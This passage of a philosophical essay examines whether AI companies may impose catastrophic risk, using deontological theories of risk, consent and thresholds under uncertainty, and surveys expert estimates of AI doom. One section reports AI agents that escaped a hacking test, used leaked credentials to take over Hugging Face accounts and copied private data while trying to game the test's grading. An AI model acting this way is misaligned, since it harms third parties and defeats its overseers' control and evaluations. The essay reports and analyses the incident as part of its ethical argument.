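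If we have a right against risk, he thinks we do not need a separate right against harm. Someone who knowingly kills another person imposes a risk of death with a probability of one. This suits threshold deontology well, because the constraints against killing and endangering life become a single constraint whose stringency depends at least partly on the size of the risk.

### The paralysis objection

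Driving slightly endangers pedestrians, and flying slightly endangers people on the ground. Smith gives the example of a man making toast, which could start a fire that kills his neighbour. If we all have a right against every risk, and nobody may infringe a right, then nobody may drive, fly or make toast. Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, argues that this problem seems fatal to any right against risk without an adequate account of how much risk matters morally.

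There are several replies, each giving a different reason why driving is permissible. An AI company that compares itself to a driver needs a reason that also applies to the company. The risk of an AI catastrophe differs from the risk of driving in that a few people impose it on everyone, nobody can avoid it, and nobody could compensate the victims afterwards.

#### A minimum size of risk

The obvious reply is that people have a right only against risks above a certain size, so Russian roulette would violate their rights but making toast would not. McCarthy sees no principled place to draw the line, and he has two further objections, which Smith develops.

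Suppose A picks one of 100,000 six-chamber revolvers at random, aims it at B and pulls the trigger. Only one of the revolvers has a bullet in it, so the chance of killing B is one in 600,000. If a risk must be at least one in 500,000 to infringe a right, A infringes no right. Smith thinks it would still be permissible to stop him by force and punish him.

The other problem concerns risks spread over many people. Suppose a man wants to get rid of a poisonous chemical cheaply. If he tips it into a pond, his neighbour will face a one in 100,000 chance of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people will each face a one in a million chance of death. If the threshold for infringing rights lies between these two risks, he infringes someone's rights only by using the pond, even though using the river would kill one person on average, 100,000 times the expected deaths from using the pond.

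An AI system that might kill everyone does not raise quite the same problem, because either everyone dies or nobody does. Each person's risk equals the chance of the catastrophe, however many people are exposed. But a fixed threshold for individual risk still ignores how many people could die. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, calculates that a one in a million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, though he hesitates to rest a prohibition on that figure alone. If the threshold were above one in a million, such a risk would infringe no one's rights.

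A fixed line also gives people a reason to divide risks up. Suppose the line is a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, and companies release a hundred systems that each fall just below it. No single release infringes a right, but together they carry a more than 9% chance of catastrophe.

Smith keeps the line but measures risk differently. He asks how abnormal it would be for the act to cause harm. An outcome is abnormal if it would need a special explanation. If the toast started a fatal fire, we would want to know about the wiring, the smoke alarm and why nobody put the fire out. If A shot B, nothing more would need explaining, since the bullet had to be in some chamber. Smith therefore counts roulette as a high risk, however many revolvers there are, and making toast as a low one.

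Whether a catastrophe caused by AI would be abnormal in this sense depends on what the company knows. The catastrophe would resemble the fire if the company had a well-understood method of controlling its system and a freak combination of faults defeated that method. If the company released the system without knowing how to control it reliably, the catastrophe would need no more explanation than the bullet does.

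This distinction seems sensible, but Smith's account can also be too permissive. He imagines that high fences and penalties for trespassing keep people away from the poisoned river. A death would then need a special explanation, so pouring the chemical in might infringe nobody's rights, even if so many people live downstream that somebody will probably climb the fence and die. Smith admits that some would find this hard to accept. A company could likewise add enough safeguards that a disaster would need a special explanation, yet still leave it far too likely. Smith mentions a combined view that avoids this problem by giving people a right against any risk that is high by either measure.

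#### Exchanging risks

Sven Ove Hansson suggests that we treat everyday risks as a fair exchange. I accept the danger from your car because you accept the danger from mine, and we are both better off than if neither of us could drive. Pedestrians and cyclists might never drive, so Steigleder describes a broader version in which people impose different kinds of risk on one another, but in roughly equal amounts overall. He doubts that anyone could tell whether the amounts are in fact roughly equal.

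The risk from AI is clearly not reciprocal. A handful of companies impose it, and a farmer who has never used a computer imposes no comparable risk on them. The companies' own staff would die in the catastrophe too, but this does not make the exchange fair. Playing Russian roulette on himself first would not entitle A to play it on B. A company might answer that everyone will share in the benefits of AI. That could help justify the risk, but it would be an exchange of risk for benefits rather than risk for risk, and the companies have set its terms without asking the people they endanger.

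Steigleder prefers to defend driving on the grounds that its risks can be controlled. A driver who pays attention and obeys the rules can be sufficiently sure of not hitting a pedestrian who does the same, and a general ban on driving would restrict her freedom too much. Similarly, manufacturers can build gas stoves that will not normally explode if people use them properly. He does not extend this defence to risks that could harm a great many people at once, even when they appear controllable.

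Those risks are impermissible unless there is a special reason for them. One such reason is that the risky practice prevents greater risks that nothing else could prevent. Some AI companies say something similar about their mission. But Steigleder adds that society must then act as an insurer for the people who are harmed, a condition that could not be met after a catastrophe that destroyed the society.

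#### Rights that small benefits can outweigh

McCarthy accepts that making toast infringes the neighbour's right. He avoids paralysis by letting the right's threshold vary with the risk, so that a small benefit is enough to justify a tiny risk. He thinks that normally no amount of good would justify some risks, such as exposing a person to high levels of radiation.

Smith objects that rights mean little if a wish for toast can outweigh them. Letting such wishes outweigh rights also seems to permit Russian roulette when the risk is small enough. McCarthy compares a Sunday drive with a game of Russian roulette that gives the player as much pleasure as the drive gives the driver. Each exposes Jones to a one in a million risk of death. To explain why only the game is wrong, he suggests that the player intends to impose the risk, whereas the driver merely foresees it.

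Smith gives counterexamples in both directions. Suppose A's toaster is broken, and somebody offers him toast if he will play long-odds roulette on B. A wants only the toast, but Smith says that being willing to impose the risk for such a trivial reward is little better than wanting to impose it. Suppose instead that A switches on his toaster purely because it might burn down B's house. That is malicious, but it would be absurd to punish him or break his fingers to stop him. These cases make it harder for a company to excuse itself by saying it never meant to endanger anyone.

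Still, McCarthy's reply works better for AI than the others do. On his theory, making toast and imposing a catastrophic risk infringe the same right, one barely and the other severely, so the theory needs neither a minimum size nor an exchange. We also don't need to settle the argument about toast, because someone who thinks the neighbour has no right against it can still believe he has a right against a gamble with his life.

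McCarthy's view faces an objection about compensation. A man who takes some of his absent neighbour's medicine to save his own life acts permissibly, but he has to compensate her afterwards. Most drivers owe nothing to the pedestrians they endanger, which suggests that they infringe no right. McCarthy replies that there are two ways to compensate people for a risk. One is to pay everyone in advance for bearing it. The other, which he calls the Natural Lottery Rule, is to guarantee full compensation to anyone who is harmed. If the guarantee is reliable, people are no worse off for being at risk. The second way is also much more convenient, because paying in advance for a one in 10,000 risk would require 10,000 times as many payments in the long run, and the person imposing the risk would have to know how large it was. In *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, Handfield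 and Pisciotta defend McCarthy's approach as a promising way to understand the moral basis of liability for negligence.

A guarantee of this kind would be worthless if humanity went extinct, because nobody would be left to pay or receive the money. The company would therefore have to pay in advance. If, for illustration, each person wanted $1,000 to accept the risk, the company would owe eight billion people $8 trillion. It would also need to know how likely the catastrophe was, which the Natural Lottery Rule was supposed to make unnecessary. On McCarthy's theory, a company that neither pays in advance nor can pay afterwards owes compensation that it has no way to provide.

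### Have people consented?

Häggström imagines a taxi approaching a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver asks his passengers whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. They refuse. Häggström points out that the driver at least asked them. Shortly before the release of GPT-5, Häggström wrote that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked very few or perhaps none of the eight billion people whose lives he might be risking.

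Consent can make a risk permissible, but Steigleder requires it to be informed and voluntary. A surgeon may rely on a dying patient's consent to a dangerous operation because the surgeon did not cause the illness. But if a worker agrees to breathe poisonous fumes because the alternative is unemployment, an employer who could easily make the factory safe may not rely on that agreement.

Häggström doubts that informed consent, as doctors understand it, can work for large engineering projects. If everyone had a veto, one refusal would stop any project that affected many people. But Hansson thinks anything less should not be called informed consent, because it leaves individuals unable to opt out. Häggström therefore looks for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He wrote in August 2025 that we had none of this. Even such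 an election could at most show that a legitimate procedure had decided for everyone, not that the losing side had consented.

McCarthy thinks that people who impose a risk should normally ask first, but need not when asking would be too difficult, for instance because there are too many people to ask. McCarthy applies this exception only to risks that are already permissible because of the good they do. An AI company therefore can't use the difficulty of asking eight billion people as an excuse unless it has shown that its risk is permissible for that reason.

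Using a product also does not amount to agreeing to the risks it poses to others. Someone who buys a plane ticket may accept the danger of flying, but she cannot accept, for a stranger, the danger that the plane will fall on his house. She has not even accepted that danger to her own house, which she would face whether or not she flew. A chatbot's subscribers likewise have not accepted the risk of a catastrophe, because they would face it even if they cancelled.

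### The right to life in international law

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the threat of human extinction from AI engages the right to life under international human rights law, and that states therefore have a duty to regulate AI.

Druzin and colleagues base their argument on the precautionary principle, which is familiar from environmental law. Under this principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures when delay could lead to serious and irreversible harm. They argue that this is now a general principle of international law and that it covers any existential risk to humanity. The right to life also places positive duties on states to protect people from threats to their lives. They therefore conclude that states must act to reduce the risk from AI even though scientists disagree about how likely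 it is.

The claim about the precautionary principle is probably the easiest to attack, and the paper acknowledges that lawyers still debate the principle's exact scope. The duty to protect life falls on states. If the argument succeeds, a government that leaves dangerous AI unregulated fails in its own obligations, but a company that releases a system doesn't necessarily violate anyone's legal right to life. A legal argument also can't prove that people have a moral right against risk. But it does suggest that tort law is a poor guide to what the law as a whole protects, because a state that must protect its people's lives from a threat has to act before anyone dies.

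## How does a threshold apply when the harm is only probable?

Threshold functions compare the number of people an act kills with the number it saves, on the assumption that the agent knows both numbers, but usually she doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* introduces the difficulty with an example from Frank Jackson. A doctor named Jill has three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C would cure it completely and the other would kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. She should prescribe drug A, although she knows one of the others would be better for him. So the act a person ought to choose given what she knows can differ from the act that would be best given all the facts.

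In another version of the poison gas train case, someone can save the people in the train's path only by blowing up a bridge. The bridge is probably empty, but there is a chance, *p*, that one innocent person is on it and would be killed. If the threshold for killing one person is fifty lives, as in Nagel's illustration, the explosion must save fifty people when someone is certainly on the bridge. It is less obvious how many it must save when *p* is 4%.

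Limiting the constraint to intended killings does not avoid the problem, because a person may intend to harm someone without knowing whether the target is innocent (Huemer 2010, *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*).

### A cut-off probability

One method applies the constraint only when the chance of killing an innocent person is above some cut-off. Below it, the agent may weigh good against harm as a consequentialist would. Suppose the cut-off is 5%. If there is a 4% chance that someone is on the bridge, saving one life is enough to justify the explosion, because one life outweighs 0.04 expected deaths. If the chance is 6%, the constraint applies in full, and the explosion must save fifty lives.

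Cut-offs appeal mainly to absolutists, who have few alternatives. Forbidding every act that might break a constraint leads back to the paralysis objection, and forbidding only acts that are certain to break one rules out almost nothing. Multiplying the badness of killing by its probability doesn't help them, because if killing is infinitely bad, so is any chance of killing, however small. Tarsney calls this result "Pascalian paralysis" in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*.

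*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson 2006) raised the best-known objection to probability cut-offs. Two skiers are heading down a mountain by different paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people. A sniper can stop them only by shooting them. Her moral theory requires her to shoot a skier who is trying to kill people, but absolutely forbids shooting an innocent one, who doesn't know what he is doing. Suppose that each skier has an independent 4% chance of being innocent, and that she may shoot only if the chance of killing an innocent person is below 5%. Each shot is therefore permissible on its own. But the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, so it seems that she may not shoot both. If one bullet could hit both skiers, the theory would apparently forbid her to fire it, yet allow her to kill them with two separate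 shots.

Huemer thinks this conflicts with a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong", which says that if each of two acts is permissible whether or not we do the other, then doing both is permissible. An absolutist could protect the principle by adding up all the risks a person takes and comparing the total with a single cut-off. But then no large society could permissibly run criminal courts. Even if juries convicted only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the cut-off, a society that held millions of trials would almost certainly punish somebody innocent. If each juror counted only her own trials, a juror who had served before might need stronger evidence than a first-time juror on the same case.

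Threshold deontologists have a further reason to worry about accumulation. Suppose there are a hundred gas trains over the years, and each time an explosion would save one person at a 4% risk of killing another. A 5% cut-off permits every explosion. Together they would save a hundred people and kill four on average, or 25 saved for each one killed, which is half of what the threshold requires.

Cut-offs also work badly for small chances of vast harm. Suppose the explosion has a one in a million chance of spreading the gas over a city and killing ten million people. The expected number of deaths is ten, but the chance is far below the cut-off, so those deaths get none of the extra weight that a constraint gives to killing, and saving ten people would be enough to justify the explosion.

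Some theories go further and let people ignore improbable outcomes altogether. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects that an agent's actions will then depend on how she describes the world. If a disaster could happen in a hundred ways, each with a 1% chance, someone who considers them one at a time can ignore them all, but someone who groups them together cannot.

### Does the risk to each person matter separately?

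Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch answered Smith and Jackson in 2008. As Tenenbaum explains their reply in *Action, Deontology, and Risk* (2017), constraints come from the claims of particular people. Each skier has a claim not to be shot unless the sniper is "morally certain" that he is guilty, which they understand as a probability cut-off. The sniper may shoot both skiers because neither has a claim against the combined risk of 7.84%, and the pair is not a further person who could have one. The same reasoning permits criminal courts, as long as each defendant gets enough protection.

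This reply does not help when the same person faces repeated risks, since he can complain about all of them. It also allows enormous harm, as with the chemical poured into the river, if the agent spreads the risk over enough people. In one of Huemer's cases, a soldier can end a just war by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. He can also end it by having a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million innocent people. If nobody may face more than a 10% risk of having his rights violated, the soldier may not shoot the brother but may destroy the city.

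In Tenenbaum's version, a man wants to drive to a shop for running shoes, but driving would release a virus that would almost certainly kill one person somewhere in the world. Each of us would face a risk of only about one in seven billion, yet he must not drive. He can foresee that there will be a victim with a claim against him, even though nobody can say in advance who it will be.

### Discounting by probability

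A second method multiplies the threshold by the probability of killing. Huemer recommends this to anyone who gives constraints finite weight. He measures the weight of a reason by how much good it takes to outweigh it. If we have a reason of weight *W* against an act that is certain to break a constraint, we have a reason of weight *p* × *W* against an act that has probability *p* of breaking it. If there is a 4% chance that someone is on the bridge, the explosion must save 0.04 × 50, or two people.

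The rescue may also be uncertain. Let *q* be the chance that it works, *S* the number of people it would save, *D* the number the act might kill, and *m* the required ratio. The act is permissible if *q* × *S* ≥ *m* × *p* × *D*, meaning that the expected number of lives saved is at least *m* times the expected number of deaths. If blowing up the bridge has only an even chance of stopping the train, four people must be in danger instead of two.

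Small risks that each meet this rule also meet it when added together, so splitting a large risk into small ones doesn't make it easier to justify. A hundred explosions that each just meet the requirement would save 200 people and kill four on average, which is exactly fifty to one.

The rule also answers Tarsney's argument against absolutists. He starts with someone who runs a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. If that is permissible, it seems equally permissible for a thousand people to do the same, for one person to do it a thousand times, or for her to impose all thousand risks by pressing a single button. It should not matter if the risks are then linked so that exactly ten innocent people will die, or if she learns their names. So she may kill ten people to save 10,000. An absolutist must reject one of these steps. But each step saves a thousand lives for each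 expected death, so a threshold deontologist who requires a ratio of fifty to one can accept them all.

For the one in a million chance of killing ten million people, the fifty-to-one rule requires saving 500. If the ratio is not constant, the requirement depends on whether we multiply by the probability before or after finding the threshold. The curve fitted earlier to Wonnell's judgments requires saving ten thousand people to justify killing ten, and about 2.5 billion to justify killing ten million. Applying the curve to the ten expected deaths gives a requirement of ten thousand, while multiplying the threshold for killing ten million by one in a million gives about 2,500. Huemer's formula gives the lower figure because it multiplies the weight of the whole reason by the probability. On either calculation, an agent who underestimates the probability by a factor of ten also underestimates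 the requirement, by the same factor if she uses Huemer's formula.

Multiplying values by probabilities is standard in decision theory, but many deontologists distrust it because it resembles consequentialism. In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar replies that the "utility" of an outcome in decision theory just measures how strongly our reasons support it, and that a full description of an outcome includes what the agent did. A deontologist can therefore give a killing more weight than a death she fails to prevent. Lazar rejects the most common justification for multiplying, that it produces the best results in the long run, because someone who believes in constraints can't justify what she does now by pointing to results over many later choices.

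He describes another justification, due to Graham Oddie and Peter Milne. It starts from the premise that an extra 1% chance of an outcome should matter equally whether it raises the total from 10% to 11% or from 90% to 91%. If that is right, we have to, roughly speaking, multiply an outcome's value by its probability. A 5% cut-off violates the premise because it gives weight to an increase from 4% to 6% but none to an equal increase from 10% to 12%.

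### Is endangering someone a different act?

Tenenbaum agrees that raising the risk to someone can't make a wrong act permissible. If a man may not drive his truck through a field because he might run over children, he may not do so in the school holidays either, when more children play there. This shows that risk matters, but not that we should multiply the wrong by its probability. Tenenbaum asks what that product would represent. If lying is wrong because it shows disrespect, a remark with a 10% chance of being a lie does not obviously show a tenth as much disrespect as a lie.

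Tenenbaum also thinks that multiplying is too sensitive to tiny differences. Suppose three people are drowning in one bay and three in another, and someone with a boat can reach only one group. She has a 98% chance of reaching the first bay in time and a 97% chance of reaching the second. He thinks she may toss a coin to give both groups a fair chance, whereas multiplying always favours the first. But this case is about choosing whom to rescue, so a threshold deontologist can let her toss the coin and still multiply when deciding whether she may endanger someone.

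Tenenbaum treats killing someone, endangering his life and exposing him to a trivial risk as different kinds of act, each with its own rule. Under his sample rules, a person ought not to kill, may endanger someone's life only for a very significant good, and may impose trivial risks for small goods. Probability alone does not determine which kind of act it is. Tenenbaum says that he is a poor driver and a much worse shot, so giving a man a lift might be more likely to kill him than firing at him from ten metres away, but only the shooting would count as endangering him. At a 4% risk, blowing up the bridge presumably endangers anyone on it, and saving even one life may be a good enough reason to do it.

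On this account, small risks add up. Tenenbaum imagines bringing his dog to work, where one colleague has a serious allergy but could suffer a reaction only if a lift trapped the two of them with the dog. He may bring the dog now and then. But if he becomes the lift operator and brings it every day, he acts wrongly, because the colleague could fairly say that this was bound to happen eventually. A series of acts can therefore be wrong even though each act is permissible on its own. Tenenbaum regards this as an advantage of the account, and compares it to the way someone can sensibly cycle to one concert but would be foolish to cycle the same route to work for ten years.

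Tenenbaum explains why vast harms call for extra caution by appealing to what people know. In his example, a llama's owner charges children to pet it and knows that it doesn't spit. Then he learns that one girl has an allergy so severe that llama saliva would leave her in agony for life. He should no longer let her near the llama. Tenenbaum suggests that, with so much at stake, the owner no longer knows that it won't spit. It would follow that even a remote chance of killing millions may count as endangering them. But the owner has learned nothing new about the llama, so it seems simpler to say that the chance of spitting is as small as before but the harm would be much greater.

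Tenenbaum's categories probably describe ordinary moral thinking better than multiplication does. But they give little guidance on how large a "very significant good" has to be, which a threshold deontologist needs to know.

### Stochastic dominance

A third method compares the chances of different results without multiplying them by anything. Tarsney introduces it with two tickets on a fair coin toss. The Heads ticket pays $1 if the coin lands heads, the Tails ticket pays $2 if it lands tails, and otherwise they pay nothing. The Tails ticket does worse if the coin lands heads, but both tickets offer a 50% chance of winning at least $1, and only the Tails ticket offers any chance of winning $2.

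Tarsney says that one option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some level. Nobody should choose a dominated option, because however good an outcome it might produce, the alternative is at least as likely to produce one at least that good.

He applies this to a man who has a ticket for a big game but may have promised to help his friend Petunia paint her house. Apart from any promise, the game is worth 20 to him and painting is worth 5. Tarsney ranks keeping a promise above both of these and breaking one below both. If there is a 50% chance that the man promised, the options compare as follows:

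| Result at least as good as | Chance if he paints | Chance if he goes to the game |
|---|---|---|
| Painting without having promised (5) | 100% | 50% |
| Seeing the game without having promised (20) | 50% | 50% |
| Keeping a promise | 50% | 0% |

Painting dominates, but if the chance that he promised were 49%, neither option would, because the game would have a 51% chance of being worth at least 20 and painting would have a 49% chance. Tarsney concludes that when one option is certainly permissible and another is certainly better apart from the moral risk, we must take the permissible one if the other is at least 50% likely to be wrong. The figure falls to 40% in a version where the man's team might lose and spoil his afternoon. These figures follow from a principle about rational choice, unlike an ordinary cut-off.

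Applied to the bridge, the argument forbids the explosion if someone is at least 50% likely to be there and fewer than fifty people need saving. When the cut-off and dominance methods do not apply the constraint, suppose that the agent simply compares lives saved with expected deaths. The number of people the explosion must save is then:

| Chance that someone is on the bridge | 5% cut-off | Discounting | Dominance |
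|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 6% | 50 | 3 | 1 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 100% | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The dominance column relies on a doubtful ranking, which puts leaving an occupied bridge alone above saving 49 people by blowing up an empty one. Keeping a promise may well matter more than seeing a game, but most of us would rank the two bridge outcomes the other way round. On that reversed ranking, only blowing up the bridge offers any chance of the best result, so leaving it alone dominates only if somebody is certainly on it.

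Tarsney admits that 50% is far too lenient for grave wrongs. For example, a judge should not feel free to sentence someone who has a 49% chance of being innocent. Tarsney presents dominance as a minimum requirement, and deontologists may add stricter ones.

To deal with accumulation, Tarsney proposes judging each choice separately and deriving the verdict on a series from those verdicts. The sniper may then shoot both skiers, even with one bullet, because she still makes two choices. But if she could only shoot both or neither, she would face a single choice with a higher risk, and might have to refuse. Tarsney concedes that this is extremely counterintuitive. His proposal also puts no limit on how many small risks a person may take.

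Dominance alone forbids nothing in the case with a one in a million chance of killing ten million people. Tarsney writes in a note that the method becomes stricter when people are very uncertain about other things that affect the value of their options. The cut-off can then fall close to zero, and it is lower for more serious wrongs. That would bring the method nearer to discounting, but the result would depend on how uncertain the agent is about those other things.

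### People in suitcases

Some philosophers use risk to challenge constraints themselves. One example is Kacper Kowalczyk's *People in Suitcases*, described in detail in *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases*, a blog post hostile to deontology. A trolley will kill two people unless someone pushes a third off a footbridge into its path. A threshold deontologist normally forbids the push. Now suppose that the three people, A, B and C, are shut in suitcases and nobody knows which of them is on the bridge. The push lowers each person's chance of dying from two-thirds to one-third, so all three have reason to want it.

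Discounting the harm by its probability does not help, because the agent is certain to kill someone. A deontologist might still allow the push because it improves everyone's prospects. But suppose it takes an hour to push the suitcase off the bridge, and the agent will see who is inside after half an hour. The push will then no longer be in that person's interest, so the agent must stop, and she will have frightened someone without helping anyone.

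Perhaps she should foresee this and never start. Kowalczyk therefore lets her choose between pushing at noon, while everyone is hidden, and pushing at one o'clock, when she will know who is on the bridge. Pushing at noon would traumatise the two survivors, so waiting would be better for them and no worse for the victim. But because she knows she would refuse to push at one o'clock, she has to push at noon.

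She might instead make a plan at noon and keep to it. But then whether she may push someone today could depend on what was in everyone's interest decades ago. A policy of killing one person to save two might once have improved everyone's chances, so this answer could also permit the ordinary footbridge killing.

A case by Caspar Hare raises a difficulty for refusing to push. Beside the first track is a second one with its own trolley and footbridge, where all three suitcases contain sand. Button A moves A to the matching position there, then topples whichever suitcase is on the second bridge, which stops the second trolley. This reduces A's risk of death from two-thirds to one-third and affects nobody else. Buttons B and C do the same for B and C. It seems right to press each button, but pressing all three moves everyone across and drops whoever was on the first bridge, which has the same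 result as pushing that person in the first place.

The best deontological answer is probably to refuse the push, and Tenenbaum's work suggests how to defend this, though he did not discuss the suitcase case. As with the virus, some particular person will die, and the agent can foresee that this person will have a claim against her. Before anyone knew where he was, the odds gave him reason to want the push, but that is not the same as agreeing to it. He is in fact on the bridge, where the push can only harm him. If all three had actually agreed, the push could be permissible.

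Tenenbaum's view about series of acts also helps with the buttons. Pressing one button is like performing a risky operation for the patient's own good, while pressing all three kills one person to save two. On this view, an agent could be permitted to press each button but not all of them. The drawback is that if she has pressed the buttons for A and B, C can ask why she won't press the last one, which would halve C's risk without raising anyone else's, and she can only reply that it would complete a killing.

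In another of Kowalczyk's cases, everyone knows who is where. A, B and C take turns on the footbridge, and the agent can push whoever is there or walk away, which stops the rotation. If she waits until the end, B and C die. Pushing C during C's turn would save B and leave C no worse off than waiting would. But if she walked away at that moment, C would live and A and B would die, so compared with walking away, the push is an ordinary killing of one to save two. Kowalczyk sets up similar comparisons throughout the rotation, so that each option seems worse than some other.

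A deontologist can reply that an option is not wrong merely because a forbidden act would have been better for someone and worse for no one. On this view, the agent may wait, although B and C will die and pushing C would have saved B. Many people will find that hard to accept, but it is less surprising from someone who believes in constraints, since she already thinks that we must sometimes let more people die.

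She can refuse the push without opposing every policy with unknown victims. If a vaccination programme lowers everyone's risk of death but kills a few people, those deaths are side effects, whereas the push uses someone's body to stop the trolley. The suitcase argument also works only if the act improves the prospects of everyone it endangers. If an act makes some people safer by putting others in greater danger, those others have no such reason to want it.

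## Where would the threshold sit for catastrophic AI risk?

To apply a threshold to an AI company, we need to know how likely the company is to cause a catastrophe and how many people would die. Nobody has measured either. People in the industry offer personal estimates of the chance of disaster, called p(doom), which range from almost zero to near certainty.

### How large do people say the risk is?

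In September 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a 25% chance that AI would go "really, really badly", a phrase that covers more than human extinction, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, puts Elon Musk's estimate at 10% to 20%. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has avoided giving an estimate, as the headline of TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026) indicates. But in September 2026 he called a 10% chance of AI destroying humanity by the end of the decade unacceptable. He added that OpenAI had not taken such a risk and would not, according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*. In Shontell's paraphrase, he also said that no gamble with humanity is OK. Taken literally, that is an absolutist position, which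 would rule out a one in a trillion chance as firmly as a 10% one.

Current and former researchers at the companies have given estimates too. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, said in September 2026 that the chance of human extinction within a decade was over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that he also said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, under human control. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both DeepMind and OpenAI, puts it at about 50%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* takes these two figures from interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research, which acknowledges that its interviewees are not a representative sample.

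Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. That month he gave a 15% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years. By November he called an AI takeover roughly a coin flip if laboratories build as fast as they can, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). He also gave perhaps a 20% chance that, within one year, AI systems with the wrong goals would stop people living normally, by killing them, enslaving them or causing collateral damage. Dir.bg's *Член на борда на OpenAI* (2026) notes that these are his personal estimates, not OpenAI's. The three figures describe different events under different conditions, so they don't show how far he changed his mind.

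Sceptics think the danger is much smaller. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, says that any figure is a wild guess but that doom is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust. At the other extreme, the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability of doom at 99.99%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports both views and quotes the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton as saying that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". In December 2024, Hinton himself guessed that there was a 10% to 20% chance of extinction within thirty years.

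Surveys gather more opinions but have their own problems. In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts asked how likely human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was. The mean answer was 18% and the median 10%. The survey, published in September 2026, had 1,489 respondents, but they were only about a tenth of the people contacted and may have been unusually worried or unusually interested.

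In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The experts gave 18 of these risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if organisations and governments took no further measures. Of the five most severe risks, AI with dangerous capabilities had the highest probability, at 21.5%. But a catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a disaster that killed nobody could qualify. Saeri and colleagues also cite a forecasting tournament whose participants gave AI roughly a 3% chance of causing human extinction this century.

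None of these figures is a measured frequency. We can estimate how often planes crash because there have been many flights, but we have no past human extinctions to count. Saeri and colleagues therefore describe their results as a summary of what experts believe.

Häggström offers a precedent for deciding under this kind of ignorance. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and thought it very unlikely, but their report called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. We now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but the test was still a gamble on the evidence the physicists had. Whether an AI company's decision is justified likewise depends on the evidence available when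 it acts, even if the danger later proves imaginary.

### What the incidents of 2026 show

In July 2026, OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's report of 26 August, as summarised in OKDIARIO's *Sam Altman, CEO de OpenAI (41 años)* (2026), an internal model reached the internet, found 14 leaked Hugging Face credentials, gained administrator permissions and copied private data into a public dataset.

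OpenAI invited two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to SMARTmania, they found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. The agents were mainly trying to find out how the test graded them so that they could get around it. In September OpenAI published six more cases of agents behaving in ways it had not authorised.

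The break-in shows that a leading company can fail to contain its own systems, and that many agents can cooperate on something nobody asked them to do. On Smith's account of risk, an outcome is abnormal if it would need a special explanation, and an escape from a test is now harder to call abnormal. But the agents were trying to do well on a test, and much more would have to go wrong before such an escape killed everyone. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. The incidents are a good reason to raise a very low estimate of the danger, but they are not enough to determine whether the right figure is 1% or 20%.

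### The Faust parameter

In Häggström's example, a taxi driver would run a 1% risk of killing his passengers to save five minutes. Häggström objects because of the size of the risk. He would not object if it were only 10⁻³⁰, because crossing a street is far more dangerous. Likewise, he thinks an AI model with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilisation would hardly be worth worrying about, so the highest acceptable risk must be somewhere above that. He leaves open whether it is as high as one in a million. He gives great weight to the 8,000 expected deaths at that level but does not treat them as decisive, because philosophers disagree about whether we should multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses at all.

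Häggström calls the highest acceptable risk the "Faust parameter", a term from *Should GPT exist?*, a February 2023 blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson, who was then working on safety at OpenAI, defined it as the greatest chance of existential catastrophe that a person would accept in exchange for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02". Häggström instead interprets Aaronson as accepting the 2% risk because AI might save us from other dangers.

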